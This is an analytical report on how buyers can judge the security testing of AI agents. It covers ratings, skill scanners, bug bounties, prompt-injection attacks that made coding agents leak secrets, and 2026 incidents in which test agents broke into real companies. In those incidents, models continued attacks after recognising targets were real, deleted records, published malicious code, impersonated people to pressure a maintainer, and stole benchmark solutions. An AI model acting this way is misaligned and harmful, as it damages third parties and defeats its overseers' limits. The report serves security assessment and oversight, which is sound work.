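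They also found almost no correlation between a company's compliance certificates and its agent's defences other than monitoring. They conclude that certificates such as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 are based on audits of the company, not the agent. That is broadly right for SOC 2 but wrong for AIUC-1, which requires testing the agent itself by attacking it. Since the defence scores mostly reflect documentation, the finding may only mean that certified companies don't publish more about their agents than other companies.

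### Missing controls and missing documents

Fin scores 1 out of 3 for output filters because Intercom documents no separate filter to keep personal data out of replies. The score could be the same whether Intercom has no such filter or has one it doesn't describe. Without a filter, the agent might send one of a shop's customers another customer's address. An undocumented filter might prevent this, but the shop can't rely on it until Intercom confirms that it exists.

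Silence in the documentation is much weaker evidence that a control is absent than open-source code with no sandbox in it, a developer's statement that a feature is off by default, or a demonstration in which private data got out. Neelou and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that output filters are "uniformly absent" from agents that operate a whole computer. All of these agents scored zero, but under the method a zero can also mean that the raters found no evidence.

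The opposite error is to assume that a documented control works. Anthropic's assistant has a sandbox that restricts where its code can send data. According to Adversa AI, a configuration bug silently reversed that restriction for several months before being fixed. A rating based on documentation would have counted the sandbox as a defence during those months.

The method is also inconsistent about how much to trust documentation. The evidence rules allow 2 points for a control the developer describes in technical detail, but another passage caps closed-source agents with unverifiable controls at 1 point per control. Fin received 2 points for four of its five controls. Applying the second rule strictly could cut its defence total from 9 to 5 and move it into the group with weak defences.

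### Whether AIRQ is independent

Adversa AI calls AIRQ the first independent security rating of AI agents. This is fair in one sense, because the rated developers don't choose the scope or approve the results, and the published method doesn't charge them a fee. But Adversa AI sells red teaming and runtime protection for agents, so it benefits when buyers conclude that agents are dangerous. Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to ask for red-team results and add outside defences.

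All three authors list Adversa AI as an affiliation. Adversa AI's *Authors & Contributors* lists eight other people, from organisations including OWASP, NIST, Cisco and CrowdStrike. It does not specify what each person did or whether their employers endorse the scores. Cisco and CrowdStrike sell security products too.

Some press coverage left out this commercial interest. Help Net Security credited the report to "independent researchers" and quoted Neelou as project lead without mentioning Adversa AI. SecurityWeek's *Security of 100 AI Agents Tested and Ranked* names the company, but despite the title, nobody tested the agents for AIRQ. The project's website, Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, states that the rating is not a penetration test or a hands-on audit.

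The conflict of interest doesn't make the scores wrong. Adversa AI publishes its formula and lists the sources behind each profile, so readers can check both. But the conflict could still bias its judgements, such as whether a control deserves 1 point or 2, and its choice of which results to promote.

Adversa AI invites corrections backed by evidence, but its contributors' page lists none, and no rated developer appears to have objected publicly. Their silence is weak evidence that they agree with their scores, since they may have complained privately or decided that a reply would draw attention to a bad score. A public log of requested and accepted corrections would show how Adversa AI handles disagreement. The company says accuracy requires at least quarterly updates, so buyers should treat the June scores as out of date by December.

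### How a scanner judges an agent skill

A skill is a package of plain-language instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. The shop's developer might download one that shows the refund agent how to book a return parcel. If the skill also included an instruction to send customers' addresses to a stranger, the agent might obey, using permissions it already has.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes how ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, checks skills. One scanner looks for suspicious patterns in a skill's text and code, such as exposed passwords. A second, VirusTotal, combines the results of about seventy antivirus engines with records of known malicious web addresses. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, uses fixed rules and a language model to judge whether the skill's instructions and requested permissions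 look risky. Another language model then weighs the three results with information about the skill's origin and classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. None of the scanners fully observes what an agent does when it uses the skill.

The three scanners rarely flag the same skills. Of 67,453 skills in a snapshot from 31 May 2026, all three flagged only 468, or 0.69 per cent. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9 per cent were flagged by only one. SkillSpector flagged 14 of the 206 skills that the registry classed as malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 150. Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners look for different things, so their disagreement doesn't indicate a defect. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners, but their argument is plausible because an antivirus engine is unlikely to flag a harmful sentence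 in plain English. The study can't establish which scanner was right, because the registry's verdicts are automated and partly depend on the same scanners.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

To measure a scanner's errors, researchers need skills already known to be malicious or harmless. Three studies ran Cisco's Skill Scanner on such collections. Its detection rate was 91 per cent in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), 2.5 per cent in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), and somewhere in between in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026). The developers of another scanner, SkillFortify, reported their own results in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026).

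| Study | Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco | 73 of 80 | 33 of 60 |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco with a language model | 68 of 80 | 40 of 60 |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | Cisco | 10 of 65 | 0 of 13 |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Cisco, local setting | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillSpector, static setting | 0% | 0.6% |
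| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillFortify, offline setting | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* | SkillFortify | 250 of 270 | 0 of 270 |

These figures can't be used to rank the products, because the researchers used different skills, settings and rules for turning a list of alerts into a verdict. SkillSpector caught nothing in its static setting, but ClawHub also runs it with a language model. Some samples of harmless skills are very small. If a scanner raises no false alarms on 13 skills, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent.

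SkillFortify's false alarm rate differed widely between two test collections. Its developers found no false alarms among 270 harmless skills, but they had generated those skills for the test. They concede that real skills, which routinely run programs and use the network, would be a harder test. SkillFortify flagged 272 of the 455 harmless skills from one source in *MaliciousSkillBench*.

In the studies by outside researchers, a scanner that caught most malicious skills also flagged many harmless ones, and one with few false alarms missed most attacks. *The Devil Wears Markdown* found that Cisco's scanner caught fewer malicious skills and raised more false alarms when a language model was added.

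Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Context Matters* that marketplaces greatly overstate the danger. They collected 238,180 skills and found that three marketplaces flagged 46.8, 23 and 6 per cent of theirs. Differences in the scanners' rules and assumptions may explain part of that gap. The researchers then compared flagged skills with the software projects they came from, to see whether the project explained the suspicious behaviour. For example, a skill that handles passwords looks less alarming if it belongs to an established password manager. Only 15 of 2,887 combinations of skill and project still looked suspicious.

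That suggests many false alarms, but it doesn't prove that the other 2,872 were harmless. Holzbauer and colleagues present their score as a way to decide what to inspect first, not as a verdict. A skill can also fit its project and still give an agent more power than the shop wants.

### What a "scanned" badge is worth

The value of a clean result depends on the scanner's error rates and on how many skills are malicious to begin with. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 skills in a marketplace are malicious. At its error rates in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Cisco's basic scanner would catch about 91 of them and also flag 5,445 harmless skills. About 9 malicious skills would remain among the 4,464 with a clean result, so a skill with a clean result would have about a 1 in 500 chance of being malicious, down from 1 in 100. To get this reduction, the marketplace would have to reject or review more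 than half its skills.

With the rates from *MaliciousSkillBench*, the same product would flag only about 111 skills, which is much easier for the marketplace to manage. But 97 or 98 malicious skills would get a clean badge that looks the same as in the first case, and a shop that installed a skill with that badge would still face about a 1 in 100 risk that it was malicious.

A skill can also change after the scan. Some marketplaces only link to files stored elsewhere, so the version a shop downloads may not be the one the scanner read. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned projects that an outsider could have taken over, affecting 121 listed skills. A useful badge would list the scanner, its settings, the date and the exact version of the files. Even then, the shop should limit what the agent can do with a new skill.

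### How the AI Agent Index differs

A buyer who wants to know whether anyone outside the company has tested an agent can find out more directly from the AI Agent Index than from AIRQ. The Index records what developers disclose, and it has some third-party testing data for seven of its 30 agents. That share is not comparable with AIRQ's 17 per cent, which counts defence points rather than agents.

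The index also keeps missing information separate from its judgements about security, while AIRQ can give a zero for either a missing control or a missing document. Neither involves reading the code and instructions in a particular add-on, as a skill scanner does. Neither can detect a test that a developer kept confidential, so a shop whose supplier is among the 23 should ask for a test report before assuming that there is none. Much of what assessors see when they work inside Anthropic and OpenAI also never becomes public.

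## Bug bounties, attack competitions and public vulnerability records

A developer choosing a tester can look at what that tester has found before. Many testers build a reputation through bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who report security flaws in its products, or through public competitions to attack AI systems. Others point to their entries in the CVE list, a public catalogue that numbers known software vulnerabilities. These records are harder to fake than marketing material, but they often omit the information a developer most needs.

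### What a track record has to contain

Suppose two testers have each found ten genuine flaws in agents like the online shop's, but one sent 12 reports and the other sent 500. Someone who sees only the ten flaws can't tell the testers apart, although the second one's clients had to read 490 useless reports. A track record therefore needs to include the total number of reports or attempts.

The record also needs to include the vulnerabilities that assessors missed. On 24 August 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, a data-transfer program built into billions of devices, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model and OpenAI's Codex Security had run out of things to find in curl's code. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that Fort's company, Aisle, then ran its own AI system on curl and within days found six vulnerabilities that received CVE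 numbers. Fort is advertising a product, but Stenberg's post was public and dated before Aisle's findings. If Anthropic and OpenAI listed only their tools' successes in curl, readers would not learn that the tools had missed these vulnerabilities.

Dates also matter because a flaw found in last year's version of an agent may not apply to this year's. The finding should also include steps for others to reproduce it. The affected product's maintainers should confirm it, since they usually know best whether the behaviour breaks a promise they made to users.

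The curl project's public vulnerability records come close to this standard. They give the CVE number, the type of weakness, a link to the original report, the date of the last change, and the names of the people who found and fixed the flaw. The total number of reports is also public. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) counts almost 600 in a little over six years, of which only a small fraction described real vulnerabilities. Seven experienced maintainers judged the reports, sometimes over several days.

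### Aonan Guan's reports on three coding agents

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on three AI agents that help programmers on GitHub, the code-hosting site: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped him, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

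The agents read text that outsiders can write, such as the title of a proposed code change or a comment on a bug report, and they run on machines that hold access keys. Guan hid instructions in the text, and each agent revealed secrets. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic's agent posted the keys in a public comment. In the attack on Copilot, the instructions were in a part of the bug report that is not visible on the page.

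*Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* points out that GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs that start when a stranger proposes a change from their own copy of a project. This default would have protected some users from part of the attack, though it's hard to estimate how many.

Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025. It asked whether the technique could also steal GitHub access tokens, confirmed that it could, and raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4, which is critical on the usual ten-point scale. In November it paid him $100. GitHub first dismissed the Copilot report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, but paid $500 in March. Google paid an undisclosed amount. Anthropic also revised the security advice in its documentation, but none of the three companies published an advisory or issued a CVE.

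SecurityV0 (2026), a security website, writes that the companies treated the reports as product bugs and handled them through their bounty programmes. That only partly explains their response, since a company can pay a bounty for a flaw and still put it on public record by issuing a CVE.

Without catalogue entries for these flaws, users got no warning from vulnerability scanners, which compare installed versions with those entries. If the shop's developer had kept one of these agents at an older version, they would have had to notice a change in Anthropic's documentation and realize that it concerned a flaw with a working attack, but most people don't reread the documentation of a tool that seems to work.

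The lack of CVEs also hurt Guan. His write-up and the press coverage are public, and the payments show that the companies accepted his reports. But a buyer comparing testers by their CVE entries would find nothing from his months of work on three widely used products, and the $100 bounty makes a finding rated 9.4 look trivial. Counting CVEs also underestimates how often prompt injection works against real products. Even three CVEs wouldn't let a buyer calculate Guan's success rate, because his published successes don't show how many of his reports companies have turned down.

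### Whether prompt injection belongs in the CVE list

There is a serious argument for leaving prompt injection out of the CVE catalogue. A CVE entry is most useful when it names a product, the affected versions and a version that fixes the flaw. The Next Web notes that the usual defences against prompt injection work only partly, so a developer may have no fixed version to list. The supplier can also change a hosted model while the software version on the user's machine stays the same. If every successful prompt got a CVE number, the catalogue would fill with entries that nobody could act on.

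The argument is much stronger for a chatbot that someone persuades to give an odd answer than for Guan's agents. The damage he showed depended on ordinary software decisions, including which strangers' text the agent read, which keys it could reach and where it posted its output. A developer can change all of these in a numbered release. The catalogue can evidently also cover flaws in software around a model, since an Anthropic tool that connects AI models to code repositories has received three CVEs for flaws that let attackers insert backdoors.

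A sensible entry would describe how the stranger's text can lead to the keys, but omit the specific prompt. It could list the affected versions and state that updating reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Users who can't update could then at least remove the keys.

An affected company's refusal to assign a CVE number isn't necessarily final. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, writes that the CVE programme has an appeals process, and that if curl refused to assign a number to a real vulnerability, someone else would. It is unclear whether anyone tried to get numbers for Guan's findings this way.

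### Gray Swan's attack competitions

Unlike bounty records, a competition can show what share of attempts succeed, because the organiser sees the failures as well as the successes. In the 2025 challenge that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, people competed for money to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the example of a contestant who got a medical assistant to open another patient's records. Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 30.

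That rate is now out of date because developers have replaced the models and attackers have had more than a year to learn. The design, in which many people attack the same agents under the same rules, has lasted better.

The later competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, with 272,000 attempts, reduced bias by showing each contestant the 13 models under random false names, so contestants couldn't single out a famous company's model. The names were listed alphabetically and the first was the default, so each model was the default about equally often. The results covered 37 tasks in two main waves and excluded a trial wave of four tasks.

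Two details limit what a buyer can learn from the scores. The organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning for most of the 13 models, to be fair to those that had none. The shop's agent may well run with reasoning on, which could make it harder or easier to fool. The organisers also distinguished between an attempt, a single exchange with the agent, and a submission, which the contestant sent in for judging. Contestants presumably submit only the attempts that look promising, so a much higher share of submissions than of attempts will succeed. A developer could honestly quote either figure, and the two would give very different impressions.

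The tasks in Gray Swan's repeat rounds, most recently in August 2026, involve causing harm that is hard to undo, such as leaking private data, deleting files or moving money. By November the company had also organised a three-week public bounty against "production agent harnesses", the programs that surround models in real products. This should make the results more representative of the systems customers use.

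Developers cite these contests in the technical reports for new models. *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the AI company Reflection, describes the repeated rounds and announces that Beam is taking part in the new bounty, which Reflection is sponsoring together with other developers. Reflection calls the bounty the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind, as a sponsor can be expected to do. Taking part shows only that a developer is willing to have its model attacked. A shop reading such a report should look for the round, the exact model and settings, and the number of attempts behind each score. If the developer gives only its rank, the shop can't tell whether the winner resisted nearly every attack or just failed less often than the others.

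### Anthropic's ledger and the 4 per cent

Anthropic has been much more open about flaws in other people's software than about the flaw Guan found in its own. It uses Claude models to search open-source projects for vulnerabilities and publishes a running count of the results. Some of this work is done through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and gives selected organisations access to Mythos to find and fix flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the public count covers only open-source software, not what partners such as Microsoft find in their own products.

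The models first produce candidate vulnerabilities. Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to try to reproduce some of these and write reports on the real ones for the maintainers of the affected projects. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for all of them.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reviewed the ledger, Anthropic's list of individual findings, as it stood on 2 November. Patrick Garrity, the researcher who wrote it, counted 217 findings marked as fixed and called the result "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives his count of another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Of the combined 5,083 reported findings, about 4 per cent were marked as fixed.

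The 4 per cent figure is the share of findings that have been fixed, and it doesn't show how often Claude was right. The unfixed findings can include false ones as well as accurate ones still waiting for a patch. A maintainer has to read the report, then write, test and release the patch, and may be a volunteer with hundreds of other reports waiting.

The ledger isn't even a very good measure of repair. Anthropic (2026), on the accompanying dashboard, counts 629 findings for which maintainers had released a patch, or 12 per cent of the 5,087 it had reported. KIberblick traces the difference between the dashboard and the ledger to the ledger's status column, which labels only 217 of the 629 as "fixed". Garrity writes that only 15 more fixes appeared between early September and November. But his September review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026),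 quoted 421 patches from the dashboard, so the dashboard count rose by 208.

In September the ledger had 202 fixed findings and 2,096 others reported, so 9 per cent were fixed. That share then fell by half, mostly because Anthropic more than doubled the number of reports and maintainers had had many of the new ones for only a few weeks.

| Question | Count on 2 November 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
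| How many reported findings does the ledger mark as fixed? | 217 of 5,083 | 4% |
| For how many reported findings have maintainers released a patch? | 629 of 5,087 | 12% |
| How many candidates have the outside firms reviewed? | 6,376 of 37,966 | 17% |
| How many of the reviewed candidates did the firms consider real? | 6,009 of 6,376 | 94% |

The last row is the closest to a measure of accuracy, but it has weaknesses. Anthropic chose and engaged the firms. It prioritises findings that look serious, so the reviewed 17 per cent are not a random sample, and the rate for the other 83 per cent could be higher or lower. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94 per cent includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Garrity finds it suspicious that the rate rose while duplicates increased. The definition largely explains this, because a duplicate is still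 a real bug, but a second report of the same bug doesn't help the maintainer.

Poireault, by contrast, overstates the result when he describes 5,276 ledger entries as validated vulnerabilities. That figure counts all entries except duplicates and withdrawn findings. Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without the outside check, and warns that these may include false positives.

Garrity also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs he attributes to Anthropic. That may weaken dramatic claims about the danger, but it doesn't make the findings less accurate. A flaw can go unexploited because maintainers fixed it before attackers learned of it, in which case the work has succeeded. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, including which ones attackers exploit, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to exploitation.

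Despite these problems, Anthropic's ledger is a better record than most assessors offer. It includes withdrawn and duplicate findings, which many companies would quietly delete, and Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after discovering more duplicates. Each entry has a hash, a short code computed from the text of the finding. When Anthropic later publishes the text, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text hasn't been altered. The dates are less reliable, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the code first appeared in public. Readers also need the maintainers' verdicts to know whether a flaw is real, since the code can only confirm that the text is unchanged.

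### What changed the minds of curl's maintainers

In early 2025, curl's maintainers had good reason to distrust reports written with AI. Stenberg (2025), *[Daniel's week] May 9, 2025* records 32 vulnerability reports to curl so far that year. Two were genuine, and at least six were "AI slop", plausible-looking reports of flaws that did not exist. Stenberg objected more to the imbalance of effort than to AI itself, since a report took minutes to generate and hours to disprove.

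According to LWN, Stenberg asked reporters to declare their use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day, and shamed them in public, which helped a little. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) dates the complete end of the bounty to 1 February 2026.

In one week of December 2025, two of the six reports were obvious slop, but AI tools had found all three real vulnerabilities then awaiting publication, according to Stenberg (2025), *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. In a later post, Stenberg credited AI tools with prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. By October he no longer wanted people to call the reports slop. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that the ones he now received were usually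 correct, though far too long.

Better models probably explain much of the change. The end of the bounty may also explain some of it, because people who sent junk in the hope of payment no longer had a reason to. The timing fits both explanations.

Stenberg (2026) found Aisle's record more persuasive than anyone else's. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, he credits the company with 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found in curl, and praises its "detailed and accurate findings". He also mentions the skilled people behind the tools. Aisle's staff had written dozens of changes to curl's code, sharing the work their reports created.

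His experience with Anthropic has been more mixed. In May, the Mythos model produced reports of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. The maintainers spent several hours checking them and found one minor vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). In November, curl received 45 more reports from a scanning service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects. VulnCheck cited an interim count for 34 of them, and Stenberg (2026), *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts on all 45: five were vulnerabilities, all minor, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was completely wrong and recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

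Of the 45 reports, 41 (91 per cent) identified a real problem, but only 11 per cent identified a vulnerability. Both percentages are fair measures of accuracy, so a vendor and a critic could each cite the one that suits them. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a minor vulnerability, partly to reduce their workload, so the 11 per cent would have been somewhat higher under the old rules. Confirmation by the affected party is valuable evidence, but that party's interests can influence how it classifies reports.

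Aisle avoided much of this trouble by labelling its findings more accurately. In September it sent curl 160 problems and said that none was a vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 25, 2026*, agreed that most were real bugs, and the maintainers fixed them in whatever order they liked. Anthropic reported its 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, so someone had to examine each one as a possible vulnerability. After the November batch, Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

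Accurate reports can still overwhelm the people who receive them. curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss*. Since late October, they have asked people to post less serious ones in public, where others can help assess them. A one-person developer of an AI agent would be overwhelmed much sooner than curl was, so they might do better to ask a tester for the five most serious findings, with proof, rather than everything a tool can produce.

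Stenberg and his colleagues could run the supplied proof and read the code themselves, so he never had to take Aisle's competence on trust. A developer who doubts outside testers could do something similar on a small scale by paying for a short test of a copy of its agent and checking every finding before agreeing to a longer test. It should choose a tester with a record of attacking agents. The 35 vulnerabilities Aisle found in curl are excellent evidence that it can find flaws in a data-transfer program, but much weaker evidence that it could persuade an AI support agent to issue a refund it shouldn't.

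## The July 2026 security tests that reached real companies

A tester with an excellent record can still run a test that harms someone. In July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each learned that AI agents in their security tests had attacked real organisations or people. Anthropic's incidents are the most relevant to a developer choosing a tester, because an outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments.

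### Claude models in Irregular's exercises

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, involving six runs.

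Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional story and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the text. The machines were actually connected to the internet, so a model that searched beyond the exercise found real companies.

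A fourth incident, which came to light in August, dated from January, about three months before the earliest one Anthropic had reported. The AI-run search used in the first review had missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incidents as serious.

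| Claude model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real |
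| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into a third party's system after failing to abort its task |

In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued the attack. Anthropic considered this incident's impact the most serious of the first three, and added in its September account that the model deleted records.

Six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, doesn't measure how often a Claude model will attack a real company when it can, because many of the reviewed runs may have had no open connection. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. A tester therefore can't rely on a newer model to stay within the permitted systems when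 the network is open.

### Who checked the network and who noticed

Neither company seems to have checked properly that the network was closed before the exercises began. Anthropic lists carefully validating every route to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, and says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

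Nobody stopped the attacks as they happened. The earliest of the first three incidents went unnoticed for about three months, and the January incident for about seven. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not detected the intrusions. The public registry's security systems removed Mythos 5's package within about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the package only from its own review. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

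The public evidence allows only a rough division of responsibility. Irregular built the environments and chose the fictional company name that matched a real one. Anthropic takes responsibility for the prompt, which contained a false statement and set no limits. It also supplied models without their usual safeguards in order to measure their full abilities. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

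The accounts differ on who left the connection open. Anthropic attributes it to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" in one passage and to a misconfiguration in another. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular. The two companies share the fault if they had different ideas of what the network should allow, but if they had agreed on a closed network, whoever set up the machines made a mistake. The written set-up instructions could show which happened, but neither company appears to have published them.

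Irregular has said little in public. In a statement in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, it describes a need for "more carefully controlled, testing environments" and argues that the discoveries show why rigorous testing is necessary. It promised a white paper, which does not appear to have come out by early December. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is generous, but it leaves open whether Irregular made an error that could also affect its other clients.

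### Why Anthropic revised its first judgement

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By this account, people had set up the tests badly, and the models had followed their instructions, mistaking everything they could reach for part of the exercise.

Anthropic partly withdrew this judgement in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model received during its attack, one at a time. The copies classed 79 per cent of them as signs of a real system. During the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified about 1 per cent that way.

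The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then wrote more often that its target might be real, but took harmful steps about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a line of text stated unambiguously that the machine was on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The research model that had stopped on its own continued the attack in most replays, so its stopping is less reassuring than it first seemed.

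The July judgement still explains how to prevent such incidents. The models went through an open connection, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened on a properly closed network. But the judgement also suited Anthropic, because a badly configured test is less embarrassing for a company that sells models than a reckless model is. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the evidence against its first account.

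METR was supposed to provide an outside view. In September, Anthropic announced a signed agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend. METR's review of the incidents does not appear to have come out by early December, though METR has published two other assessments of Anthropic this autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the company's August risk report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) covers how much AI speeds up the company's research. The eight weeks may have ended only recently, or the two may have extended them, so the missing review isn't suspicious yet. For now, almost everything the public knows about the four incidents comes from Anthropic.

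### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

AISI tests how well new models can hack. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes an exercise in which the institute gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it concedes that only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

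Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 per cent). However, the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them.

AISI's security team noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran.

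Mistakes in some prompts had led agents to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, and AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Better prompts would probably have helped only partly, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI itself decided to open the network, and it admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its staff are among the most experienced testers in the world, so a developer shouldn't treat a tester's reputation as proof of a safe set-up. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed an unrelated incident at another testing partner, according to the website Noqta.

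### What Anthropic paused and changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It also paused some higher-risk training of unreleased models for several weeks. By the end of August it had restarted its own tests and allowed outside testers to resume theirs. A new program monitors its internal tests. If a model tries to escape or use an unexpected internet connection, the program blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

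Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to several practices. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and someone should verify this before each evaluation. The tester should first let the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close human supervision, and confirm that the exercise can be solved. During the test, the tester should monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and stop any run that goes out of scope.

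Prompts should also contain instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim is false, as it was in Irregular's exercises, the model has reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the simulation.

These rules are sensible, and most would have helped in July. But Anthropic doesn't specify whether the developer or the tester should verify that the network is closed, which is what went wrong with Irregular.

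### OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR's six days

OpenAI ran its tests on its own systems, but it let outsiders investigate afterwards. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August.

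According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions for the investigation, and OpenAI limited the period to 26 June–13 July. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

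For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts found with a simpler and broader search. To check the new set, the investigators took 100 random messages that agents had sent each other and looked for the transcript where each one was written. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the messages. METR says the extra data led it to expand and revise its report significantly.

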